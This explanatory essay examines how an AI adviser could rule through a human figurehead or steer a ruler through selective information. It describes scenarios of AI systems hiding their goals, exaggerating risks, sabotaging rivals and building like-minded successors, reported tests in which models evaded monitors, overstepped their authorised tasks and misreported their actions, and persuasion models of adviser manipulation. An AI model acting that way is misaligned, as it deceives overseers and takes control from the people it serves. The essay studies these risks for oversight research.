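The mayors found it hard to rule without a king. By the usual account, the mayor Grimoald put his own son on a Frankish throne in the 650s and died for it. Charles Martel left the throne empty from 737, but his sons put another Merovingian on it in 743, when they faced revolts. One of the sons, Pippin, took the crown himself in 751, after the pope approved.

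Shoguns, military rulers who received their title from the emperor, governed Japan for most of the period between 1192 and 1867. For about a century, regents from the Hōjō family controlled the shogun, so both the emperor and the shogun were figureheads. The arrangement also carried a risk for whoever held the real power. In 1858, Emperor Kōmei refused to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and the shogun's government signed it anyway. This showed who made the decisions, but it gave the shogun's enemies a cause. Within ten years they had overthrown the shogun's government in the name of Kōmei's son.

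An AI could need a human ruler for the same reasons, and it would have a similar reason to keep him away from people who might support him. But contemporaries generally knew that mayors and shoguns held power, whereas an AI that fears being switched off would want to hide its power. Mayors and shoguns also depended on warriors who could desert them, and their deaths could start fights over succession. An AI that controls drones and can copy itself might have neither weakness.

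The comparison is most misleading about what happens to everyone else. The mayors and shoguns needed farmers to feed their armies and pay taxes, so they had a reason to keep the country populated. In the Race ending, robots do this work by 2030, and the AI has no further use for the population or its leaders.

### The chief executive who might be a figurehead

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells nearly the same story with a human winner. The chief executive of OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside, so in August 2027 he has his company's AI systems secretly made loyal to him. The government then creates an Oversight Committee, on which he is only one of several members, and takes away his special access to the AIs. He has formally lost power, but Agent-4 exaggerates the risks to dissuade the other members from seizing more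 control for themselves, and it builds Agent-5 to be loyal to him as well.

In 2028, the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. Agent-5 now advises almost every ambitious person, but it helps OpenBrain's chief executive most and secretly sabotages his rivals. After his ally wins the presidency, the chief executive becomes a special adviser and gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people. AI Futures Project compares him to a shogun and the president to a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats settle everything with him before the two presidents hold a ceremonial meeting.

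The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observed that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of that year. Rivals with equally capable AIs could audit OpenBrain's AIs more effectively and would be harder to absorb.

Two further assumptions are that, by the time it matters, developers can give AIs the goals they intend, and that it is still difficult to check what goals an AI has. AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to see how anyone could be sure an AI has the intended goal if nobody can check. Both could still be true, since a training method could work even if no test could confirm the result. But the chief executive would then need another reason to trust the method. He might point to its success on weaker AIs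 whose goals were easier to check, but he would be assuming that it still works on AIs clever enough to fool the test.

If that assumption is wrong, the chief executive is a figurehead too. AI Futures Project says that a takeover by a chief executive with aligned AI and one in which the AI exploits him and later turns on him "look basically identical from the outside". In both cases, the AI advances his career, hides its real goal from the government and builds a successor that shares that goal. The president would be a figurehead for the chief executive, who would himself be a figurehead for the AI. Japan had a similar arrangement under the Hōjō regents, when both the emperor and the shogun were figureheads.

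| | Race ending | CEO scenario as written | CEO scenario if alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds office | The president and the committee | The president and the committee | The president and the committee |
| Who insiders think decides | The officials whom the AI advises | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Whose goals the AI pursues | Its own | The chief executive's | Its own |
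| Who could stop the AI | Probably nobody after 2027 | The chief executive | Nobody, once it is strong enough |

The last two columns differ only in facts that a visitor to the White House could not observe. Even the chief executive might not observe them, because both kinds of AI would obey him for now. If both kinds are equally likely to give good service, years of good service are not evidence for either. In that case, a ruler who starts out 90% confident in his AI may well feel surer after a thousand sound recommendations, but he should still be 90% confident.

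### What OpenAI could verify in 2026

Developers can observe more than a visitor could, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. But this written reasoning became less reliable as evidence in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's own document on GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model is able to do this but not that it is inclined to.

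OpenAI also says that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The loss of monitoring makes this less reassuring, because fewer visible violations could mean better behaviour or better concealment. OpenAI reported no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, which counts somewhat against concealment.

Some safety experts worried more that other companies would copy and extend an architectural technique used in Astra until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

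OpenAI found problems in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved it in September 2026, before its planned October release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier report in which OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

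These tests caught a model that overstepped and misreported, so developers can detect some of the conduct expected of a disloyal adviser. The tests did not establish what the model was ultimately trying to achieve, and may not have needed to, because misreporting is reason enough to withhold a product. A ruler wants to know whether an AI that passes such tests would still serve him if it could safely stop, which is harder to establish.

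### What could separate the two readings?

An open conflict between the ruler's aims and the AI's would be the most direct evidence of who is in command. If the ruler orders the AI to give up something it wants and it refuses, he learns that he is not in command. For obedience to count as evidence that he is, the AI would have to give up a great deal, such as control of the army's drones to another supplier's system. Even then, obedience would prove little if the AI could later reverse the loss.

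An AI's refusal to follow an order can also mislead observers about who is in control. The AI in the CEO scenario aims both to advance the chief executive's interests and to follow his wishes, and these can conflict. If he drunkenly ordered it to disband his bodyguard, a loyal AI might refuse. An observer would need to see whom the refusals benefit over many such disputes.

A succession provides a second kind of evidence, because an outsider can see whether policy changes when the ruler dies and an heir with quite different goals takes over. Suppose the heir cares only about restoring light to the cities, but the data centres keep getting their electricity and each new explanation for this sounds reasonable. An outsider could then predict policy better from the AI's goals than from the heir's. But an AI loyal to the dead ruler might also follow his wishes over the heir's, so the outsider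 would need to know what the dead ruler had wanted.

Replacing the AI can reveal whose goals it serves only if the replacement is independent of it. In both scenarios, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to share its goals, and AI Futures Project notes that passing on loyalty to the chief executive amounts to aligning Agent-5 with Agent-4. An observer therefore cannot tell from a smooth handover whose goals the AI has passed on. A successor that people built without the old AI's help would be a better test, particularly if the old AI tried to obstruct it.

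An independent audit can test an AI's loyalty without a crisis, but its value depends on how often a disloyal AI would pass. Suppose that the ruler is 90% confident in his AI, that a loyal AI would pass the audit 95% of the time, and that a disloyal one would pass 80% of the time. A pass would raise his confidence only to about 91%. If a better test let a disloyal AI pass just 10% of the time, a pass would raise it to about 99%. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an advanced AI.) In the CEO scenario, rival companies audit Agent-5 with weaker AIs and find nothing wrong. They remain suspicious, with good reason, but officials attribute their suspicion to envy.

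Outside audits have found problems that a developer's safeguards might otherwise mask. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. With OpenAI's standard safeguards off, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, a doubt that would also apply if the tests had found no problems.

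### Would a cautious ruler be deterred?

AI Futures Project suggests that the risk of being exploited might deter people from attempting a coup with secretly loyal AIs, since they may need to be unreasonably confident in both assumptions about alignment. Daniel Filan made much the same argument to Tom Davidson.

Secrecy makes it harder for a plotter to check an AI for hidden goals. He has to keep everyone else from discovering the AI's real goal, and an audit good enough to reassure him would also expose the plot. He could run private tests, as Davidson suggests, but he would have few people to help him, and the AI in the CEO scenario already does most of the research. He also can't invite rival companies, foreign experts and political opponents to look for hidden goals, as a government could if it openly bought AI to serve its constitution.

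But the deterrent works only on people who worry about misalignment, and Davidson expects companies not to worry much about it. AI Futures Project describes the combination of its two assumptions as a fairly common view, particularly at leading AI companies, and says that safety researchers there tend to be more pessimistic about alignment. The executives best placed to attempt a takeover may therefore be surrounded by people who share their optimism. The chief executive in the scenario also moves toward world domination in steps, rather than choosing once between it and safety. He believes the government is about to take his company, so he arranges the secret loyalties first and puts off deciding whether to use them. By the time he has reason to doubt the AI, it may already be advising the president and designing weapons for the army, and he can no longer be sure he can remove it.

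## How does dependence on AI for information take decisions away from a ruler?

A ruler can lose control of decisions to his AI adviser even while he commands the army and could dismiss the AI. This is epistemic capture, in which a ruler depends on a source of information and judgment that he can no longer check, so the source steers his decisions. The ruler whose drifted adviser recommends the data centres is an example. Two economic models show how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly well. Both are mathematical arguments about people, not measurements of what governments do with AI.

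### Why a ruler stops checking

By Aghion and Tirole's formula, the adviser decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases, where *E* is the probability that the ruler is informed and *e* is the probability that the adviser is. If the AI is informed in 95% of cases and the ruler in 60%, the AI decides 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of them. If the ruler is informed in only 5%, the AI decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

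A ruler may have good reason to check less. Checking takes time and money, and it helps him only if it leads to a better decision. An informed ruler gets his favourite project, worth *B*, instead of the *e*α*B* he can expect from the AI's proposals, where α is the average value to him of the AI's favourite project as a fraction of *B*. The gain from being informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*, and he does best to keep checking until the time and money needed for a little more certainty are worth as much as the gain from it. The more he trusts the AI (a higher α) and the more it knows (a higher *e*), the sooner he stops.

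An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose *B* is 1 and the effort of becoming informed with probability *E* subtracts 0.625*E*² from the ruler's benefit. His best choice of *E* then satisfies 1.25*E* = 1 − α*e*. He informs himself in about 60% of cases when α is 0.26, and in about 5% when α is 0.99. But he has to choose *E* based on what he believes α to be, and goal drift can make that belief false.

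| The ruler's attitude | α he believes in | True α | Cases he checks | Cases the AI decides | His payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified distrust | 0.26 | 0.26 | 60% | 38% | 0.47 |
| Justified trust | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5% | 90% | 0.94 |
| Misplaced trust | 0.99 | 0.26 | 5% | 90% | 0.28 |

The ruler who wrongly trusts the AI expects 0.94 but gets 0.28. He would have done better to distrust it and carry out the extra checks.

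The ruler would probably notice drift this large fairly soon. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that the ruler and the adviser prefer the same project. The ruler checks five decisions in every hundred, and in three or four of those five he would find that the AI had recommended something he didn't want. Slow drift is much harder to notice. If α slips from 0.99 to 0.9, he finds about one disagreement in every 200 decisions, which he could easily attribute to an honest difference of opinion. Even this assumes that he checks independently of the AI. If he relies on the AI for the underlying figures when he checks its proposal, he isn't informed in the model's sense.

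A superior who is overloaded or rushed also checks less. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with more subordinates learns less about what each is doing. An AI that runs several ministries could send a ruler more proposals than any person could read. Aghion and Tirole also note that company directors who first see the annual report when it is ready for approval usually have to approve it. In a version of their model where the superior investigates only after receiving a proposal, a short deadline makes the investigation cursory. A subordinate whose plan the superior wouldn't like may so gain by submitting it late, although the lateness could arouse suspicion.

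When subordinates are human, the ruler gains something from this loss of control, because they put more effort into finding good projects if they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole find that this makes it always worth having somewhat more subordinates than the superior can comfortably supervise. An AI that works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it would not give the ruler this benefit.

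A well-informed adviser may also have a reason to keep the ruler ignorant. An informed ruler chooses the option he likes best, which gives the adviser a fraction β of the most it could get. If the ruler is uninformed, the adviser gets its best outcome with probability *e*. The adviser therefore gains from helping him investigate only if β is greater than *e*. When *e* is 0.95, even an AI that would get 90% of what it wants from the ruler's own choice does better if he doesn't look into the matter.

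An uninformed ruler still has one defence when some proposals would be worse for him than doing nothing. He can refuse to approve any proposal until the adviser proves that it isn't one of them. But he has to be able to verify the proof, and this defence only rules out the harmful proposals. The adviser can still choose whichever of the others suits it best.

### How accurate advice can steer a ruler

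Aghion and Tirole's ruler defers because he knows too little about the options. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can steer someone by choosing what to investigate, even if that person correctly understands every report he receives. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible, and the same numbers apply to a ruler judging a military threat.

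Suppose the ruler hears rumours of foreign attacks, and 30% of the rumours are true. He mobilises the army if he thinks an attack is at least 50% likely. The AI wants him to mobilise every time, because mobilisation brings it more computing power. If nobody investigates, he never mobilises, since 30% is too low. If the AI finds out and reports the whole truth, he mobilises in 30 cases out of 100.

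The AI can do better by designing an inquiry with two possible results, an alarm and an all-clear. When an attack is coming, the inquiry always produces an alarm. When no attack is coming, it produces an alarm with probability 3/7 and an all-clear otherwise. Out of 100 rumours, the 30 true ones lead to 30 alarms, and the 70 false ones lead to 30 alarms and 40 all-clears. Half of the 60 alarms are true, so after an alarm the ruler correctly puts the probability of an attack at 50% and mobilises. He mobilises 60 times, although he knows only 30 of the rumours are true.

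No other inquiry would make him mobilise more often. A rational person's beliefs must average to the probability he started with, here 0.3. If he mobilises in a share *p* of cases and thinks an attack at least 50% likely in each, those cases alone contribute at least 0.5*p* to the average. Since 0.5*p* can't exceed 0.3, *p* can't exceed 0.6.

The inquiry does not make the ruler right more often. Without it, he never mobilises and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, he is still right in only 70, made up of the 30 true alarms and the 40 all-clears. He would have been right in all 100 if he had been told the whole truth.

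He couldn't discover this by keeping a record of the AI's forecasts. Half of the alarms turn out to be true, as the AI told him. The all-clears are never wrong, so no attack ever surprises him, which may even increase his trust. To see the problem, he would have to ask whether the AI could have run a more informative inquiry, and he may depend on the AI for that answer too.

This result depends on a strong assumption about commitment, which is that the ruler knows how the inquiry works and the adviser cannot falsify or hide its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. They also show that the adviser can withhold some results without changing the outcome, as long as the ruler can verify what it reports. An AI might meet the condition if the ruler's engineers fixed its procedure in advance and kept a log of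 the results.

An adviser that can't commit itself in this way can't do any better, so 60% is the most it can achieve. But this limit holds only if the ruler understands the inquiry. A ruler who wrongly took every alarm to mean a 90% chance of attack would mobilise each time. The AI could then raise an alarm for every rumour, at least until he noticed that 70% of the alarms were false.

The adviser's advantage also depends on the ruler's all-or-nothing response. Suppose instead that he mobilises the army in proportion to the danger, calling up 30% of his reserves if an attack is 30% likely and half of them if it is 50% likely. His beliefs must average 30%, so his call-ups must too, whatever the adviser chooses to investigate. A ruler can therefore partly protect himself by responding in proportion where possible, but many important decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty or launch a coup,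 are all-or-nothing.

### The dictator's information problem

Dictators have a particular reason to want new sources of information, because people are afraid to tell them the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the harder it is for him to know how many of them really support him. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes the same conflict in censorship. Authoritarian governments want to stop their opponents from organising, but they also want to know what citizens are angry about, which people don't reveal when they can't complain in public. Some governments therefore run opinion polls whose results only officials may read.

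The people around a dictator often make this worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the regime safer for now, but it also makes the consequences of losing power worse for the dictator. He then cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, and so makes more mistakes. The model is meant to explain how a calculating dictator can end up in an informational bubble.

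An AI adviser seems to offer a dictator both loyalty and competence. It may know more than any minister, and it has no relatives to put in power. A frightened dictator may therefore be more tempted to depend on AI than a prime minister, who also gets information from a hostile press. The dictator is also less able to check the AI's advice, because he has spent years replacing competent officials with loyal ones. This is an inference from the model, which isn't about AI.

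AI may not give a ruler more accurate information if its data come from the same frightened officials. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and that machine learning can't fix this. They also expected biased systems to do more damage under authoritarian rule, where fewer people can openly criticise the results. Farrell later described these arguments as plausibility claims.

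Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, produced evidence for a similar argument. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese social media company's model for finding politically sensitive material. When citizens censor themselves, such a model has little dangerous language to learn from. In Yang's simulations, training on much more of the same censored data barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors didn't control, improved it significantly.

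Yang tested a tool for censors, and today's far more capable systems might infer more from poor data. But if the result carries over to advisers, a dictator's AI could be wrong about the same things he is. He would then lose control over the outcome without the AI gaining anything it wanted. This is a different danger from an AI adviser whose goals have drifted, and which understands the situation but misleads him.

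A regime's survival also doesn't show that its information is good. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of informants and reports from local officials, and may not need especially accurate data about public opinion. If so, a ruler can stay in power for decades without finding out how badly informed he is.

Even with good data, someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies action. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that a ruler faces this choice with every predictive system. If he sets the threshold low, the police punish harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if he sets it high, they miss real threats. The article describes China as tightening and then abruptly loosening its controls for this reason. A ruler who lets his AI set the threshold has handed over much of the decision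 about whom to arrest, even if he signs every warrant. In the mobilisation example, the AI's advantage comes entirely from choosing how many false alarms to allow.

### The council in Project Fortress

80,000 Hours' scenario about Apex shows how one supplier could capture a whole government. Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs Project Fortress, the programme that consolidates American AI development. Three seats aren't enough to win a vote, but Apex also supplies the security systems, data analysis and advisers.

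In 2032, the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI. The combined company would control 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's architecture and subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger mostly consult weaker models from Apex or Paradox, which argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

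The president still has the right to object, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms his *E* is close to zero, because he has no forecast of his own to compare with the council's. A second opinion doesn't help the citizens much either, because both suppliers would benefit from the merger. Once the proposal is dropped, nobody can find out whether the collapse would have happened, so the models' forecast can't be proved wrong.

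80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised, and it shows only that these steps are consistent with one another. An AI that served its own goals instead of those of Apex's executives would need the same conditions: a single source of advice, no outsider capable of checking it, and questions whose answers never become known.

### Are people in power too savvy for this?

People who hold power are often good at noticing when others are trying to use them, so it may seem implausible that they would accept dishonest advisers. Before giving the AI another ministry to run, a dictator could ask it whether the change would weaken him, and selfishness alone would make him act on the answer. He would presumably ask early, before anyone could delude him. Members of a company's board would have the same reason to ask about changes to how the company is run.

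This is a good argument if the AI is loyal when he asks. A loyal AI that understands politics could warn him about ambitious ministers, flattering officials and institutions that no longer serve him. It could also warn him that its successors might drift, and advise him to keep a staff who can check them. But if the AI has already drifted, he is relying on the adviser that is misleading him to tell him so. The objection is therefore better evidence that a ruler with a loyal AI would keep power than that he would notice when the AI stopped being loyal.

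Being savvy doesn't help much within the two models either, because both already assume that the decision-maker is savvy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and she still convicts 60% of defendants. Aghion and Tirole's superior chooses the best amount of checking given what she believes. If a loyal AI had advised a ruler to keep a checking staff, he would still have a reason to cut the staff's budget after every year in which they found nothing.

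A savvy ruler can find other sources of information, and the mobilisation example shows how valuable they could be. Suppose he has his own expert, who investigates every rumour and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's. With only the expert, he mobilises in 38 cases out of 100, 24 of them justified. The AI's best response, by the method Kamenica and Gentzkow give for a listener with her own information, would be an inquiry that separates the rumours into a large group that are 20% likely to be true and a small group that are 80% likely. The ruler follows his expert on the large group and always mobilises for the small one, which makes about 43 mobilisations. Without the expert, the AI could raise the number of mobilisations from 0 to 60, but with him it can add only about five.

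The expert protects the ruler only if the expert gets his information independently of the AI. If he just reads the AI's summaries and agrees with them, he adds no protection, and the ruler is back at 60 mobilisations. Human experts may well come to depend on AI as much as rulers do, since it would make them faster and, most of the time, more accurate.

Rival AI advisers could be harder to fool than a human expert. They might also have opposing interests, which would give each a reason to disclose what the other left out. 80,000 Hours allows that strong competition could put equally capable AI in many hands. But rivals that learned from the same data, or from each other's answers, may miss the same things. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three advisers misses a slanted report 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If half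 of each adviser's failures come from a flaw that all three share, they all miss it in about 10%. Yang's result is consistent with this, since data from a different source helped far more than more of the same data. Advisers could also make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a second opinion. If the AI reports that missiles will arrive in ten minutes, an expert who needs a day to check the report can't help, and a rival AI can help only if it has its own sensors. A ruler who insists on human review may also fall behind a competitor who doesn't. If his AI is loyal, he can avoid this by letting it act quickly and deciding later how to use what it gains for him. But a ruler who isn't sure of his AI's loyalty needs time for that review before it acts.

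Finally, no human can check an AI's answers to some questions, such as whether rejecting a treaty would have led to war. When two AIs disagree about such a question and no person can follow either argument, the ruler has to choose between them by their past record or by which of them he finds more persuasive. A misaligned adviser could earn an excellent record on things he can check, such as harvest forecasts and promises to build bridges, and mislead him only about the treaty.

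Where people can still check the facts, independent experts remain a ruler's best protection, and a ruler who pays for them is much harder to capture. But a dictator has a reason not to want them, because people who know the true state of the army and the economy without relying on his AI are also the people best able to organise a coup against him.

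## How far do officials and other decision-makers defer to AI today?

Politicians and military officers already consult AI, but the best-known cases in government give little evidence of whether they defer to it. Leaders defer when the advice settles a question they would otherwise have decided differently or examined themselves. Experiments have measured deference more directly, but mostly among students and members of the public who spent seconds or minutes on a task.

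### AI advice in government

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he might ask what others had done, or whether to think the complete opposite. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* describes the criticism that followed. His spokesperson replied that the practice did not involve sensitive information.

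The chatbots had no official role, so Kristersson could ignore any answer he disliked. Asking a chatbot for the opposite view may even protect a leader, because it can produce an objection that his staff are afraid to raise. This helps less if the staff used the same chatbot to write the first opinion. An interview can't show whether he deferred, because it can't establish what he intended before he asked or what he did afterwards.

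In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to manage and award all public contracts. He promised that this would free the process of corruption (MercoPress, *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders*, 2025). A week later, Diella's avatar said in an address to parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

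The second description was more accurate. Diella began as a virtual assistant that guided citizens through the government's online portal, and Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was still technically a chatbot five months after its appointment. An Albanian IT expert told her that no public evidence showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. It was also unclear at first who could overrule Diella. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* reported that the extent of human oversight was unknown, but MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says that the government will not leave procurement to Diella alone.

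Diella is therefore close to the reverse of the figurehead ruler, because the AI has the title while humans apparently have the power. The humans who matter most are those who run the system at AKSHI, a state agency. In December 2025, an Albanian court put senior AKSHI officials under restrictions, including house arrest, during an investigation into alleged corruption in tenders for digital services. The investigation doesn't concern Diella itself, but if an AI did award contracts, a bribe-payer could target the officials who maintain it instead of those who judge the bids.

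The actor whose face and voice Diella uses has sued the government, saying she agreed to their use only for the original assistant. Rama has announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. None of this shows that an AI has awarded a contract.

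Two less famous Albanian projects may give AI more influence than the minister has. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes how the government uses AI to translate its laws and align them with European Union law. The government also plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants' tasks include summarising proceedings that a member missed and suggesting responses during debates. If members come to rely on the assistants, one supplier will shape both what they know of a debate and what they say in it.

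The American military used AI on a much larger scale in 2026. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command relied extensively on the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. Maven combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to identify targets. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

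The commanders still made the decisions and could overrule Maven. But a commander who approves a target within minutes may have agreed with the analysis or may have had no time to find a reason to disagree. Before the war, an American unit that used Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, which leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

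Deference can also come from an organisation's rules. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. An operator who follows such a rule isn't necessarily under the AI's influence, because commanders decided in advance how much to trust it.

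### Experiments on following AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting such advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people, at a time when military practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

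Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds and ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of the real rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

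Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. An adviser's reputation mattered more than whether it was human or AI. Participants changed their answers most often for a well-tested human, and less often for a human still in training than for an AI still in training. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

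Reliance on the AI also varied with how much people knew about AI. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience would change their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A leader who has just begun to use AI may therefore rely on it more than a novice or an expert would. These percentages measure reliance on AI and not automation bias alone, because half of the versions of the advice were correct and a changed answer was not always a mistake.

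Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These shares include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

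Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% or 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of these rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it apparently includes many in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Following the advice meant switching to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44% figure therefore probably overstates aversion considerably. The researchers also acknowledge that it can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

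The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, although it may not be due to their training, because they also did much better during practice and answered three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, whether it was human or AI. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. A government would want its officers to make this distinction, but they can do so only if the adviser is described honestly.

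*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. None of them found automation bias. The first two sampled 605 and 904 people, and the third sampled 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people showed selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them wary.

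*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on automated advice, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A long record of good advice thus makes people worse at catching the occasional bad recommendation. A ruler whose adviser drifts after years of loyal service would face this problem.

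### Experiments on persuasion

Advisers in the aircraft experiments gave only an answer, but language models can also argue for it, respond to objections and keep going. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how well they do this. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

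The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
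| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

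False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their human or AI partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. This weakens the case for relying on attentive listeners to notice when an adviser makes things up. The restriction suggests that insisting on short memos and taking time over them would be a more practical defence, though even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

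In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows an effect on behaviour as well as on stated opinions, but the stakes were far smaller than in a decision involving half a country's electricity.

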